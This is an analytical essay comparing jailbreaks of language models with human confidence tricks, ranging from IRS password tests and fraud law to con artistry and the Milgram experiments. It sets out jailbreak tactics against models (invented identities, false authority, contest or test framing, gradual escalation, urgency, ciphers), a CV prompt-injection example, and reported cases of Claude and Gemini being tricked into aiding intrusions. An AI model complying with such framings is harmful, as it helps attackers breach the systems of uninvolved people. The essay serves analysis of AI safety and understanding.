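# Jailbreaks and Confidence Tricks: Does Being Fooled Show a Lack of Understanding?

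## Jailbreaks, confidence tricks and the question of understanding

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks need no technical skill. The user might invent an identity, claim to have permission, call the request a game, start by asking for something small or say the matter is urgent. Swindlers used all of these tricks on people long before computers existed. People fall for them, but some critics take a model falling for them as evidence that it does not understand what it reads. Has anyone drawn the same conclusion about human victims, and if so, when and with what justification?

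One trick has been played on people and then on models. In December 2004, auditors telephoned 100 employees of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, and claimed to be from the computer helpdesk, fixing a network problem. They asked each employee to give a login name and temporarily change their password to one the caller suggested. Thirty-five did both, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *While Progress Has Been Made, Managers and Employees Are Still Susceptible* (2005). In a similar test in August 2001, 71 of 100 employees agreed to change their password. The agency's rules forbade employees to share a password with anyone of any rank, and employees had to acknowledge those rules every year.

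In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a spying campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude, Anthropic's model, to break into computer networks. Anthropic had trained Claude to avoid such work, but the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and presented the job as defensive testing. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the deception lasted long enough for the group to launch attacks on roughly 30 organisations, a handful of which succeeded. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a case in which the refusal is easier to see. A hacker with links to China asked Gemini, Google's model, to find weaknesses in a system that the hacker had already compromised, and Gemini replied that a detailed response would not be safe. The hacker then posed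 as a player in a capture-the-flag contest, a competition in which people practise computer break-ins, and Gemini helped.

Anthropic calls what happened to Claude "social engineering", in quotation marks. The term means deceiving a person into giving up information, access or money instead of using a technical attack. The entry *social engineering* in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary collects several official definitions, and in every one the target is a person. The older term, confidence trick or con, means a fraud that wins the victim's trust and then exploits it. Applying either term to a model assumes that models and people are alike in some way as victims.

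### How a chatbot comes to refuse

In a guide to attacks on AI systems, NIST (2025) describes the stages of training a language model, using InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, as an example. Developers first train the model on a huge quantity of raw internet text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. After this stage, the model can continue almost any text, including text that nobody would want a product to generate.

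The developers then train the model on a much smaller set of good answers, so that it learns to respond as an assistant would. Next, people compare alternative answers to the same request, and a separate model learns from their choices to predict which answer they would prefer. The developers use these predictions as scores in a last round of training, which adjusts the language model towards answers that score highly. If the people comparing answers choose a polite refusal over a recipe for poison, similar refusals become more likely.

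Companies also write down what they want refused. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented a version of the company's rules meant to cover every reason its models should refuse a request. Many companies put further filters around the model, often smaller models that classify its inputs and outputs, as Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) explain in *Guarding the Guardrails*. A refusal may therefore come from a filter, and a trick that fools the filter gives little evidence about what the model behind it understands.

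The later training discourages harmful answers without reliably removing the ability to give them. NIST describes two ways attackers reach that ability. They can set the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, as role-play does, or they can put the request in a form that the model can process but its safety training did not cover, such as a cipher or a less common language. Only the first is much like a confidence trick, because con artists don't usually succeed by putting a request in code.

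### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user deceives the model, whereas in a prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material the model reads so that it acts against its user or operator. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides an instruction in a CV to approve it, and the model follows the instruction, harming the recruiter, who did nothing wrong.

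In practice, people use these terms less consistently. The programmer Simon Willison complained in a post that people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking (Willison, 2024), and in *Adversarial Machine Learning* he made the same complaint about an earlier edition of NIST's guide. The 2025 edition classifies jailbreaks under "direct prompting attacks". MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks, extends the word to tampering with the model's weights, which does not involve persuasion.

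Security writers' explanations of prompt injection reflect the two sides of the dispute over understanding. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls it a type of social engineering and compares it to the phishing emails that trick people. David C explains it by how the model works. A database keeps instructions apart from data, whereas a language model receives both as one stream of tokens and predicts what comes next, so it "doesn't understand" the text in the way a person does. David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy" because it has powers that an outsider can always try to exploit. David C thus reasons from how the model works to its being easy to fool, while the critics considered here reason from its being fooled to a lack of understanding. David C's explanation could be right even if the critics' inference is bad.

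### Five tactics

The comparison depends on tactics that a deceiver can use on a person or a model with little change. Giarrusso and colleagues sorted jailbreaks into seven families, drawing partly on attacks that 48 master's students tried on a small Italian model. Three of the families include most of these shared tactics: impersonation and fictional scenarios, claims of special privilege, and persuasion. *Social Engineering (security)*, from the engineers' professional body IEEE, illustrates pretexting against people with someone who poses as a support technician or an auditor. The IRS callers were auditors posing as technicians. A copy of Wikipedia's article *Social engineering (security)* describes two more cases.

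| Tactic | What the deceiver does | On a person | On a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretexting | Invents an identity or situation that makes an improper request look legitimate | Auditors phone tax employees as helpdesk technicians with a network to fix | Iranian state hackers tell Gemini they are students on a final project, as Google Threat Intelligence Group reports |
| False authority | Claims a rank, office or permission that he or she does not have | A stranger pins up an official-looking notice with a false helpdesk number, then asks callers for passwords, an example from *Social engineering (security)* | A user declares that the model is running in an administrator's mode, a type that Giarrusso and colleagues list |
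| Fictional frame | Presents a real act as play, a test or a story, so that ordinary rules seem not to apply | Invented example: a visitor tells a guard that opening the door is part of a drill | A hacker presents a real break-in to Gemini as a contest |
| Incremental commitment (foot-in-the-door) | Obtains a small agreement first to make a larger one likelier | A stranger starts a chat on a social network, gains trust gradually and goes on to get bank details, also from *Social engineering (security)* | A user opens with harmless questions and works up to the forbidden one, as in the Crescendo attack that NIST describes |
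| Urgency | Applies pressure to act before there is time to check | Invented example: a caller says the bank will freeze an account within the hour | A user claims an emergency or a closing deadline, another type in Giarrusso and colleagues |

Real attacks mix these freely. The capture-the-flag story was both a pretext, because the hacker was not a contestant, and a fictional frame, because the target was not a practice machine. A helpdesk caller who uses a false identity also gains some of the authority that comes with it.

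### The inference and the reply

The inference from susceptibility is the step from "it was fooled by this" to "it does not understand". Written out, it has a premise that is easy to leave unspoken:

1. By a trick, a user got the model to do what its developer had trained it to refuse.
2. Whoever understood the request and the rule against it would not have been fooled by that trick.
3. Therefore the model did not understand the request or the rule.

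The argument is valid, so it succeeds if its second premise is true. Even then, the conclusion covers only one request and one rule. To conclude that "the model understands nothing", a critic needs a further premise, that a gap in understanding in one place means a gap everywhere.

The parity argument is the reply that people are fooled in the same ways and are still credited with understanding. It works as a reductio, which means that it adopts the hidden premise and derives something false from it:

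1. Suppose that whoever understood would not have been fooled.
2. The same trick fools people.
3. Then none of those people understood the request and the rule.
4. But some of them did.
5. So the supposition is false.

A single person who understood a rule and was still tricked into breaking it is enough to show that being fooled doesn't prove a lack of understanding. After the IRS auditors revealed the test, some of the employees admitted that they had known they were not supposed to share a password and had done it anyway. If this argument is sound, the critic has not proved that the model lacks understanding, but the argument gives no reason to think that the model does understand.

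A critic can resist the argument at several points. The boldest response is to accept line 3 and hold that the people did not understand either. The IRS auditors come close to this when they write, in the same document that records the admissions, that some staff "still do not understand the rudimentary computer security practices" of protecting passwords. CBS News' *Official* reported that in a 2007 retest 61 of 102 people complied, and only eight checked with the inspector general or the security offices whether the caller was genuine. This time Max Baucus, chairman of the US Senate's finance committee, spoke of "reckless disregard" in the committee's statement *Baucus Concerned With Computer Security Violations at IRS*. That is an accusation of fault, and it is hard to disregard a rule recklessly without some idea of what it requires. Yet Baucus also wanted the IRS to make sure that all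 employees "understand and carry out" the requirements. Officials were evidently not choosing their words with this argument in mind, and they did not clearly distinguish not understanding the rules from not caring about them.

Another critic might deny that models and people fall for the same kind of trick. Willison (2026) quotes researchers who removed the style from a set of prompt injections without changing what a human reader would take them to mean. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The meaning of the text was therefore not what had fooled the models, and the parity argument has no comparable case of a person being fooled.

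A weaker premise survives the reductio, namely that a victim without understanding is more likely to be fooled than a victim with it. Being fooled is then evidence, and its strength is the chance of falling for the trick without understanding divided by the chance of falling for it with understanding. Suppose all 100 employees in the 2004 test understood. The chance with understanding is then about 0.35. The chance without it cannot exceed 1, so a single success multiplies the odds against understanding by at most 1/0.35, or a little under three. At the 2001 rate of 71 in 100, the ceiling is about 1.4. These numbers are rough, because the auditors did not draw their sample at random and people may be a poor yardstick for models. But they suggest a problem for the critic, since the better a trick works on competent people, the less it can reveal about a model, and the most telling failures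 would be those that least resemble confidence tricks.

### Four things a victim may lack

"Did not understand" can cover several different failings, and the reasons that the 35 IRS employees gave help to pull them apart.

A victim may not know a relevant fact, such as that the caller is an impostor or that a rule forbids the request. Some of the employees had not heard of social engineering or of the password requirements. Others were having network trouble that day, so the call seemed genuine. A chatbot often has only the user's word for who is typing, and Google's analysts point out that the hacker's questions would have been harmless coming from a real contestant. Willison (2026) quotes a similar verdict on a reported jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable model, that the prompts "worked because they were defensive requests". In the spying campaign, the operators also hid the wider purpose from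 Claude by splitting the work into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

A victim may know the facts and still not understand what the act means. An employee might change a password as asked without realizing that this gives a stranger access to everything the account can open. Critics of language models seem mostly to have this failing in mind. None of the recorded reasons quite matches it, though people who lacked this understanding would be unlikely to report lacking it.

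People can also be fooled because they misjudge which of two norms should take priority. An employee should keep a password secret but should also help a colleague who is repairing the network. Some employees said they were willing to assist in any way once the caller mentioned the helpdesk. Others doubted the caller and could not find the name in the agency's address book, but they gave that warning sign too little weight and changed the password anyway. The closest equivalent in a model is the conflict NIST describes between following instructions and refusing to do harm.

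The last is freedom from pressure. Several employees hesitated until their managers approved the request, and TechTarget's *What are social engineering attacks* notes that many such schemes rely on fear of punishment as well as willingness to help. It is unclear what would count as pressure on a model, which has no manager and no job to lose. Even so, claims of urgency can make a model more likely to comply, according to Giarrusso and colleagues, and since 2024 researchers have tested human persuasion techniques on models.

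Here, "understanding" means knowing the relevant facts and grasping what the act means, unless a source uses the word otherwise. In this sense, the hidden premise is strong, because it requires that bad judgment and pressure never lead someone who understands to comply. That is hard to reconcile with the employees who searched the address book in vain. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* draws a similar distinction for the company's own models. It attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe behaviour to harmful values, to limited knowledge of themselves, the world or the context, or to a lack of the wisdom needed to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. A model that believed a false story about a security test could have failed only because its knowledge was limited, even though its values were good and it grasped the request.

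## How law and criminology judged the victims of tricksters, 1703 to 1952

### Making a fool of another

In 1703 the judges of the Queen's Bench in London heard the case of a man named Jones, who had got money from someone by pretending that a third person had sent him to collect it. They held that this simple form of pretexting was not a crime. Chief Justice John Holt asked whether they were to indict one man for "making a fool of another". The victim could still sue.

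Jones would have fared worse by using a false token, an object such as a forged letter that seemed to confirm the lie. Playing with loaded dice was also a crime, because it was "such a cheat as a person of ordinary capacity cannot discover". By contrast, the victim of a bare lie could have asked for proof. In *R v Wheatly* (1761), a brewer charged a customer for eighteen gallons of beer but delivered sixteen. The brewer escaped punishment because the customer could have measured the beer. Later judges took their general rule from that case. In *People v. Babcock* (1810), the New York Supreme Court said that a fraud was criminal at common law only if it would affect the public and if "common prudence and care were not sufficient to guard against it".

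The judges in the Massachusetts case *Commonwealth v. Warren* (1809) stated the rule more harshly. They said the law of cheating protected people who used "due diligence and precaution", not those who suffered through "their own credulity, carelessness, or negligence". Cheating by false weights or conspiracy remained a crime because it could fool even prudent people. Anyone who had simply believed a liar had to go to the civil courts.

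Early judges did blame victims, but mostly for carelessness. Telling a victim that common prudence would have prevented the loss assumes that the victim was capable of it. This is hard to reconcile with the inference that being fooled shows a lack of understanding. If only people who did not understand could fall for a bare lie, it would make no sense to blame them for failing to check it.

In January 1789, a court in Calcutta considered the case of Goordial, who had believed that Ramlochun could license him to keep a certain kind of house. The reasoning recorded at the time was that Goordial "must have been a fool" to believe it, and that Ramlochun was not indictable for making a fool of him. This is a conclusion about the victim's mind drawn from the success of the trick, and the critics of language models reason the same way. Goordial evidently did not know who could grant licences, but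 nothing suggests that he misunderstood what a licence was.

We can also learn little about the victims' psychology from these cases. The judges were deciding which frauds deserved a criminal trial, and they could send victims of other frauds to a civil court. They had little reason to ask what a victim had been thinking, and the short reports of a case like *Jones* do not record it.

### Knowing what one is doing

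In cases about incapacity, judges did have to ask whether a person could understand the transaction. In the leading English case on wills, *Banks v Goodfellow* (1870), the judges required someone making a will to understand what a will does, how much property there is to leave and which people have a claim on it. John Banks believed that evil spirits and a man who had died years before were pursuing him. The judges upheld his will because the delusions had no bearing on it. Some earlier judges had held that the mind is a single thing, so that unsoundness in one part made the whole unsound. The judges in *Banks* rejected that premise. Critics who infer from one failure that a language model generally lacks understanding rely on a similar one.

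English judges probably came closest to inferring a lack of understanding from susceptibility to tricks when they applied the law on guardianship. In *Ridgeway v Darwin* (1802) the lord chancellor, Lord Eldon, said that his court could protect people who were not strictly insane but whose weakness of mind left them "liable to be robbed by any one". Being easy to cheat did count towards a finding of incapacity in such cases. But Eldon was describing a lasting vulnerability to any thief, alongside a general inability to manage one's affairs, and one successful trick would not have shown that someone was in this condition.

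Five years later Eldon decided *Huguenin v Baseley* (1807). A widow had let a clergyman, Baseley, manage her affairs, and had then settled property on him and his family. Eldon set the gift aside. He said the question was "how the intention was produced", not whether she knew what she was doing.

Under the doctrine of undue influence, a person may understand a transaction, and even intend it, and still not be bound by it because someone produced the intention improperly. Courts tried undue influence and mental competence as separate issues. *Undue Influence*, a newspaper item of 1869, notes that people often pleaded undue influence against a will, but that most such cases depended on whether the testator was mentally competent. *Hall v Hall* was an exception. The testator was "undoubtedly sane", so the jury had to decide only whether his wife had exerted undue influence over him, and they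 found against the will.

Sir James Wilde, the judge in *Hall v Hall*, told the jury that persuasion is lawful. Pressure becomes undue, he said, when it overpowers "the volition without convincing the judgment", a line quoted in Radcliffe Chambers' *Undue Influence and Duress* (2019). Sir James Hannen's test for juries in *Wingrove v Wingrove* (1885) required that the testator, if able to speak, would have said "this is not my wish, but I must do it". Nobody could say that about a will without some idea of what it did. Lord Hobhouse said explicitly in a 2001 House of Lords case, quoted in Adkinson's *Under the influence?* (2008), that the law protects the victims' weakness, "not their inability to comprehend".

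For nearly two centuries, English judges have had a settled doctrine, undue influence, for cases where someone understood and gave in anyway. It covers only some of the tactics relevant to this comparison. It fits urgency and false authority fairly well, since both can work by pressure. It fits an invented identity less well, because a person who believes a false helpdesk caller wants to help and is mistaken about who is calling, so the caller has no opposing wish to override.

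For lies of that sort the courts drew a different line, between fraud about what a document is and fraud about why to sign it. Suppose a swindler persuades a landowner to sell him a field by lying about a plan to build a sewage works next door. The landowner knows that the paper is a sale, and the lie concerns only the reason for selling. The sale is voidable, so it stands until the landowner cancels it, which may be too late once an innocent buyer has paid the swindler for the field. If the swindler instead says the paper is a petition, the landowner never meant to sell and may be able to plead *non est factum* ("it is not my deed"). If the plea succeeds, the document is void from the start and even an innocent buyer gets nothing.

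Judges kept the plea narrow because it can ruin innocent people. In *Foster v Mackinnon* (1869), an old man with poor sight signed the back of a bill of exchange, which would make him liable for a debt, after someone told him it was a guarantee. The judges held that he would not be bound if he had not meant to sign such a document and had not been negligent, and they ordered a new trial. Rose Gallie, a 78-year-old widow, had broken her glasses and signed a paper without reading it, believing that she was giving her house to her nephew. The paper transferred the house to the nephew's associate, who mortgaged it. In 1970 the House of Lords ruled that the paper bound her, partly because she had meant to give up the house anyway and partly because she had not taken enough care.

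*Non est factum* is the only part of this body of law in which a trick leads directly to the conclusion that a normally competent person did not understand. The conclusion follows because the swindler lied about what the act was, so a victim who believed the lie must have been wrong about it. The conclusion does not follow when the lie is about the reason for acting. The tax employees who changed their passwords for a fake technician knew they were doing so, and on this test they were deceived only about why.

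A fictional frame is harder to classify, because calling a real break-in a contest both gives a false reason for doing it and misdescribes what it is. Judges had similar trouble with documents. For decades they distinguished a mistake about a document's character from a mistake about its contents. In Gallie's case, the House of Lords abandoned that distinction as unworkable and asked instead whether the document was radically different from the one the signer had in mind.

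### The trusting and the suspicious

Criminal law meanwhile began to protect more of the people who believed liars. Parliament's *Obtaining Money by False Pretences, etc. Act 1757* made it an offence to obtain money or goods knowingly by a false pretence, and over time the courts stopped requiring a token. In the preamble, Parliament described the injury that "subtle Stratagems, Threats and Devices" did to "industrious Families". More people were buying and selling on credit, often with strangers whom they could not easily identify, so a rule that left everyone who believed a lie to sue increasingly harmed trade.

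Edward Hyde East, who wrote a standard treatise on criminal law in the early nineteenth century, explained that the new offence existed "to protect the weaker part of mankind, because all were not equally prudent". But he doubted whether it covered a pretence that was obviously absurd, or one that the victim could have exposed on the spot. Judges argued over this question for the rest of the century.

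North Carolina's judges disagreed over whether the criminal law should protect people who could have avoided being tricked by taking ordinary care. In *State v. Simpson* (1825) a debtor asked to see the court judgment against him so that he could find out the amount and pay it, then kept the paper. Judge Henderson thought it bad policy to bring in the criminal law over an injury that "common prudence might have guarded against". In *State v. Phifer* (1871) the state's judges were inclined to think that the debtor had rightly gone free, but they refused to adopt Henderson's reasoning. They thought that lawyers had been relying on English decisions made under the law before the Act of 1757. The prudence test for common-law cheating survived, and a jury in *State v. Hood* (1901) heard it read aloud from a textbook.

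A sentence in *State v. Mills*, an 1840 Maine case, is the hardest to reconcile with the view that judges saw only carelessness in victims of fraud. The defendant had obtained a colt and some money by passing off a horse as another one, known as the Charley. The judges refused to limit the offence to lies that prudence could not have detected, because this would leave unprotected "the weak and imbecile, the usual victims of these pretences". They evidently associated fraud with feeble minds, but they were reasoning from weakness to the risk of being defrauded. That weak people are the usual victims does not imply that a given victim is weak, any more than the fact that most people with measles have a rash shows that most rashes are measles. Nor did the judges suggest that the man who took the horse, believing it was the Charley, was an imbecile.

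The US Supreme Court eventually considered what kind of person falls for an obvious lie, in a case about encyclopedias. Salesmen for the Standard Education Society told people that the company had chosen them, because of their prestige in the community, to receive a free set of books. The salesmen said customers would pay only for a loose-leaf service that kept the set up to date, at $69.50, reduced from a regular price of $150 or sometimes as much as $200. In fact, $69.50 was the ordinary price of the books and the service together. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, ordered the company to stop.

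The appeal court struck out the parts of the order that dealt with the free books. Judge Learned Hand wrote in its opinion that the judges could not take seriously the idea that a buyer would be "fatuous enough to be misled" in this way. On Hand's reasoning, anyone who understood the offer would see through it, so no ordinary buyer could really have been deceived. The inference from susceptibility has a similar hidden premise. Critics of language models start from that premise too, but they know that the deception worked, so they conclude that the model did not understand.

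When the case reached the Supreme Court in 1937, Justice Hugo Black answered that testimony from buyers in ten states, among them teachers, doctors and college professors, proved "beyond doubt" that the scheme had deceived its victims. Black wrote that a lie obvious to "those who are trained and experienced" can still deceive people with less experience. The relevant experience is presumably with salesmen, which a professor may lack. Black did not conclude that the doctors and professors had failed to understand an offer to sell them books, as they must have if being fooled shows a lack of understanding. His reasoning is essentially the parity argument, though he used it to protect customers and was not concerned with what understanding is.

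Black also rejected the old objection that the victim should have been more careful. He wrote that there is "no duty resting upon a citizen to suspect the honesty" of people he does business with, and that laws protect "the trusting, as well as the suspicious". Some judges followed him reluctantly. In *Book-of-the-Month Club v. Federal Trade Commission*, a case about a book club's use of the word "free", Judge Jerome Frank (1953) wrote that his court felt "obligated" to uphold the Commission's order because of Black's decision. In 1983 the FTC partly returned to expecting care from consumers, announcing that it would ask whether a practice was likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances.

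Both Black and the judges in *Warren* could accept that a victim understood perfectly well. They disagreed about policy, specifically who should bear the loss when trust is misplaced. The change in the rule between 1809 and 1937 therefore doesn't show that anyone had learned anything new about victims' minds.

### Confidence and its victims

The word "confidence" entered the vocabulary of crime in the summer of 1849, when New York police arrested a man known as William Thompson, whom the *New York Herald* called the "Confidence Man". Thompson, who was well dressed, would start talking to a stranger in the street and then ask whether the stranger had enough confidence in him to lend him a watch until the next day. Some people agreed, including Thomas McDonald, who lost a gold watch worth $110. About two months later, McDonald spotted Thompson in the street and had him arrested.

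The *Herald* supposed that the victims took Thompson for an acquaintance they could not quite place. If so, they understood his request and complied because of a false belief about who he was, and perhaps because they were embarrassed to admit that they did not recognise him. *The Literary World*, a New York weekly, carried the view that the swindles reflected well on human nature because they showed that people could still trust one another. That reading is sentimental, but judges in Massachusetts had called much the same behaviour negligence, so the success of a trick does little by itself to settle how its victim should be judged.

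By the early twentieth century, swindlers were running far more elaborate frauds. David Maurer, a linguist at the University of Louisville who studied criminal slang, described them in *The Big Con* (1940), largely from interviews with con men. The main one was the "big store", a fake betting room or brokerage in which the staff and the other customers were all accomplices. An outside man, or roper, found a wealthy traveller, gained his or her trust and introduced an inside man, who offered a dishonest way to make money. In one version, the inside man claimed that he could delay racing results long enough for a friend to bet on a horse that had already won.

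The accomplices then let the mark, their word for a victim, win a small amount, which Maurer's informants called the convincer. After working out how much money the mark could raise, the accomplices sent the mark home to get it. The large bet then failed through an apparent mistake, and the last tasks were to get the mark quietly out of the way and make sure the police did nothing. The con used several tactics found in modern jailbreaks. The small win is a form of incremental commitment, the store is an invented situation built like a stage set, and betting that is about to close leaves the mark no time to check.

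The marks Maurer described were often able and successful, and many were business people with their own money. Maurer thought they were fooled more because they were willing to profit dishonestly than because they lacked intelligence. The design of the con supports this, since the mark has to understand why knowing a result in advance makes a bet safe, and has to be able to raise a large sum. Con men called marks who were too dull to see the advantage on offer "lop-eared", and found them hard to cheat.

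The big con is therefore a problem even for the weaker claim that being fooled is some evidence against understanding. Someone who cannot follow the story about delayed results has no reason to bet, so falling for it is, if anything, evidence that the mark understood the story. It is not evidence that the mark understood the real situation, though it is easy to confuse understanding one with understanding the other.

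Maurer's picture calls for caution. Con men chose their targets for wealth, so any sample of their victims will include many successful people, whatever the link between ability and gullibility. Con men also benefit from saying that they cheat only clever crooks. And greed explains little outside the big con. Thompson's victims lent a watch to a man they half thought they knew, and the encyclopedia buyers accepted what they took to be a gift.

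The sociologist Goffman (1952), in *On Cooling the Mark Out*, focused on what a con does to the victim. Goffman's outline of the con is close to Maurer's: the operators gain the mark's confidence, offer a gamble that the mark "understands to have been fixed in his favor", allow a win and then take everything. If the mark protests, one of the operators, the cooler, stays behind to console the mark and make the loss easier to accept, because a victim who complains to the police is bad for business.

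Goffman thought the size of the loss could not fully explain the marks' anger. Many marks, especially in America, believe they are too shrewd to be fooled, and joining a sure thing is a chance to prove it. By joining, they give up the excuses that used to protect them, such as never having had a fair chance. When they lose the money, they have "no defense for not being a shrewd man". The cooler's job is to give them a new way to see themselves.

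Goffman's marks do draw a conclusion about their own minds from the success of the trick. They conclude that they are not shrewd, though they can still explain exactly what the bet was and why it looked safe. Even that judgment may be too harsh, since the operators were professionals who had built a whole room to deceive one person. Goffman gives no interviews with marks or counts of how they reacted, so his essay is better read as a theory of humiliation than as a finding about how often it happens.

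Goffman extends the theory beyond crime to people who lose a job, fail an examination or have a proposal of marriage turned down. Some losses, such as retirement because of old age, do not reflect on the loser. Others become "ultimate proof of an incapacity", and the person loses face as well as the role. People can judge the same loss differently, because one circle may see bad luck while another thinks the loser deserved it. Goffman also notes a growing tendency to take a "clinical or naturalistic" view of failure instead of a moral one, a view that psychologists later applied to gullibility.

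Of everyone who judged the victims of fraud in this period, con men came closest to saying that a person who falls for a trick lacks something other people have. According to Goffman, they protected themselves from remorse by arguing that the mark is "a fool and not a full-fledged person", someone with a taste for illegal gain but without the decency to admit it or the capacity to succeed at it. But they needed to believe this, and they made their living from marks who could follow a complicated story.

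## Experiments on obedience and compliance, 1963 to 1984

### A deception at Yale

From the 1960s, psychologists staged deceptions, counted how many people refused to go along and questioned participants soon afterwards. Judges and con men had mostly seen the people who fell for a trick, so they seldom knew how many others had refused, and they could only guess what the victims had been thinking.

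In the most famous of these deceptions, Stanley Milgram recruited 40 men for what he called a study of memory and learning at Yale University. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes a deception staged almost as carefully as the big stores run by David Maurer's con men. Each man met an accountant whom Milgram had trained to pose as another volunteer. The two drew slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner, but both slips said "Teacher", and the accountant always took the role of learner. A high-school biology teacher in a grey technician's coat played the stern experimenter. The shock machine was a fake with a professionally engraved panel, and each participant received a real 45-volt shock to convince him that it worked.

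The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room. The participant then tested the learner on pairs of words and gave a shock for each wrong answer, raising the voltage by 15 volts each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and, for the last two, "XXX". At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter told the participant to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the participant objected, the experimenter used four set replies in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on", and ended the session if the participant still refused after the fourth.

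All 40 men gave every shock up to 300 volts. Five refused to go any further and nine more dropped out by 375 volts. The other 26 went all the way to 450.

Milgram listed thirteen features of the situation that might explain the obedience or the strain that came with it. Yale was well regarded, the research seemed worthwhile, and the learner, like the participant, had apparently volunteered. The experimenter said the shocks were painful but would do no permanent damage. The participants had little time to think and nobody to talk to. Milgram thought the basic conflict was between two deeply ingrained habits, not hurting people and obeying a legitimate authority. These explanations still had to be tested, because every participant in this first experiment faced the same situation.

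Milgram asked the men how much the last few shocks hurt, on a 14-point scale, and their average answer was 13.42. Many of them sweated, trembled and dug their fingernails into their flesh. One observer saw a confident businessman become "a twitching, stuttering wreck" within 20 minutes. The man muttered that they should stop, but he obeyed to the end. Milgram did not conclude that the men failed to understand pain, and the businessman's distress suggests that he grasped what he seemed to be doing.

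Milgram also asked people to predict the results. Fourteen Yale psychology students read a detailed description and guessed, on average, that about one participant in a hundred would go to the end. Milgram's later article *The Perils of Obedience* reports that psychiatrists considered a version in which the learner demanded to be freed at 150 volts, and expected about one in a thousand to give the highest shock. These forecasters evidently assumed that hardly any normal person who knew the shocks hurt would carry on. Inferring a lack of understanding from susceptibility relies on a similar unstated premise. Milgram gave up the premise rather than conclude that the 26 men from the New Haven area who went to the end did not know what pain was.

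A critic of language models could fairly reply that Milgram had separate evidence that the men understood, whereas a model's understanding is in dispute. But then the case against the model rests mainly on the lack of such evidence, and the jailbreak adds much less.

### Playing along with the experimenter

A participant who saw through Milgram's deception would have had an innocent reason to press the last switch. Milgram reported that nearly all the men believed the shocks were real. But the psychiatrist Martin Orne had grounds to doubt that people in experiments believe an apparent danger is real. He had given people long, pointless tasks, even making them destroy their own work, and they kept going because they assumed the experimenter had a sensible purpose.

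Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, re-examined apparent evidence that hypnosis could make people harm themselves and others. Rowland and Young had reported that hypnotised people would pick up a dangerous snake, reach into concentrated acid and throw acid at an assistant. The same people recoiled when asked, while awake, whether they would do such things. Orne and Evans repeated Young's experiment and got the same behaviour from both hypnotised people and people who were not hypnotised. The participants who were awake assumed, correctly, that the researchers had taken precautions.

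Orne and Evans asked whether the participants saw the acts as dangerous, which is close to asking whether they understood. Their explanation allows that the participants knew what acid does and also believed, with good reason, that a researcher would not let them get hurt.

A fictional frame can work this way on someone who understands danger. The person reasons that the usual consequences will not follow, and a deceiver can exploit that reasoning by making a real act look like an exercise, as criminals have done. The hacker who told Gemini that a break-in was part of a contest did the same. Orne and Evans, however, gave their participants a true frame, since the experiment and its precautions were real. Their results show why a sensible person might go along with a dangerous-looking request, but not how often people would do so when the reassurance was a lie.

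In 1968 Orne and a colleague, Charles Holland, applied this argument to Milgram's experiments. They thought many participants had probably suspected the truth, since the experimenter sat calmly by while a man appeared to be suffering. Decades later, Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed an unpublished study by one of Milgram's assistants and found that, in most versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed the learner was in pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts. Some of the apparently obedient men may therefore not have been fooled, in which case Milgram's 65% overstates how many people would knowingly hurt a stranger on request.

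This matters for the parity argument because a man who had seen through the trick is not an example of someone who understood and was fooled anyway. But it would be hard to dismiss every participant this way. The businessman, for example, did not behave like someone who thought the shocks were fake.

Milgram went on to vary the situation. An article in Scientific American describes a pilot study in which the learner gave no sign of distress and almost everyone went to 450 volts. Seeing a man in pain makes the harm clearer than a label on a switch does, so participants in a separate room may have understood less about what they were doing. But 40% of those who sat in the same room and watched the learner still obeyed to the end.

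Milgram later proposed that obedient people enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and stop feeling responsible. The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam think this account makes the participants too passive. They argue that people continued because they identified with the scientific project and believed it was worth the distress it caused. Their view fits a result from a partial replication that Jerry Burger published in 2009. All the participants who heard the last of the four replies, that they had no other choice, refused to go on. That reply most resembled an order and appealed least to the value of the research.

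Burger ended the procedure at 150 volts to spare participants the most distressing part, and about 70% were ready to go further, according to Info Nexus' *The Milgram Obedience Experiment*. This figure is not directly comparable to Milgram's 65%, which counted people who had reached 450 volts. Still, Burger's result suggests that willingness to continue past an early protest had not disappeared since the 1960s. Dariusz Doliński and colleagues also found high obedience in a Polish replication in 2017.

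According to Reicher and Haslam, the participants understood the shocks and gave science too much priority over the learner. According to Milgram in his later account, they handed responsibility to someone else. Neither explanation treats obedience as a sign that people did not know what a shock was.

### An order by telephone

Charles Hofling and colleagues tested trained people at their ordinary work, whereas Milgram's participants were doing an unfamiliar task in an unfamiliar room. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him. He asked each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, twice the maximum daily dose on its label. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation when he arrived, in about ten minutes.

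The call combined a pretext, false authority and urgency, much like the calls that auditors made to tax employees decades later. A nurse had good reason to refuse, because hospital rules did not allow medication on a telephone order, the drug was not on the ward's stock list and the dose was double the limit. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses began to comply before a hidden observer stopped them from giving the pills, which were harmless.

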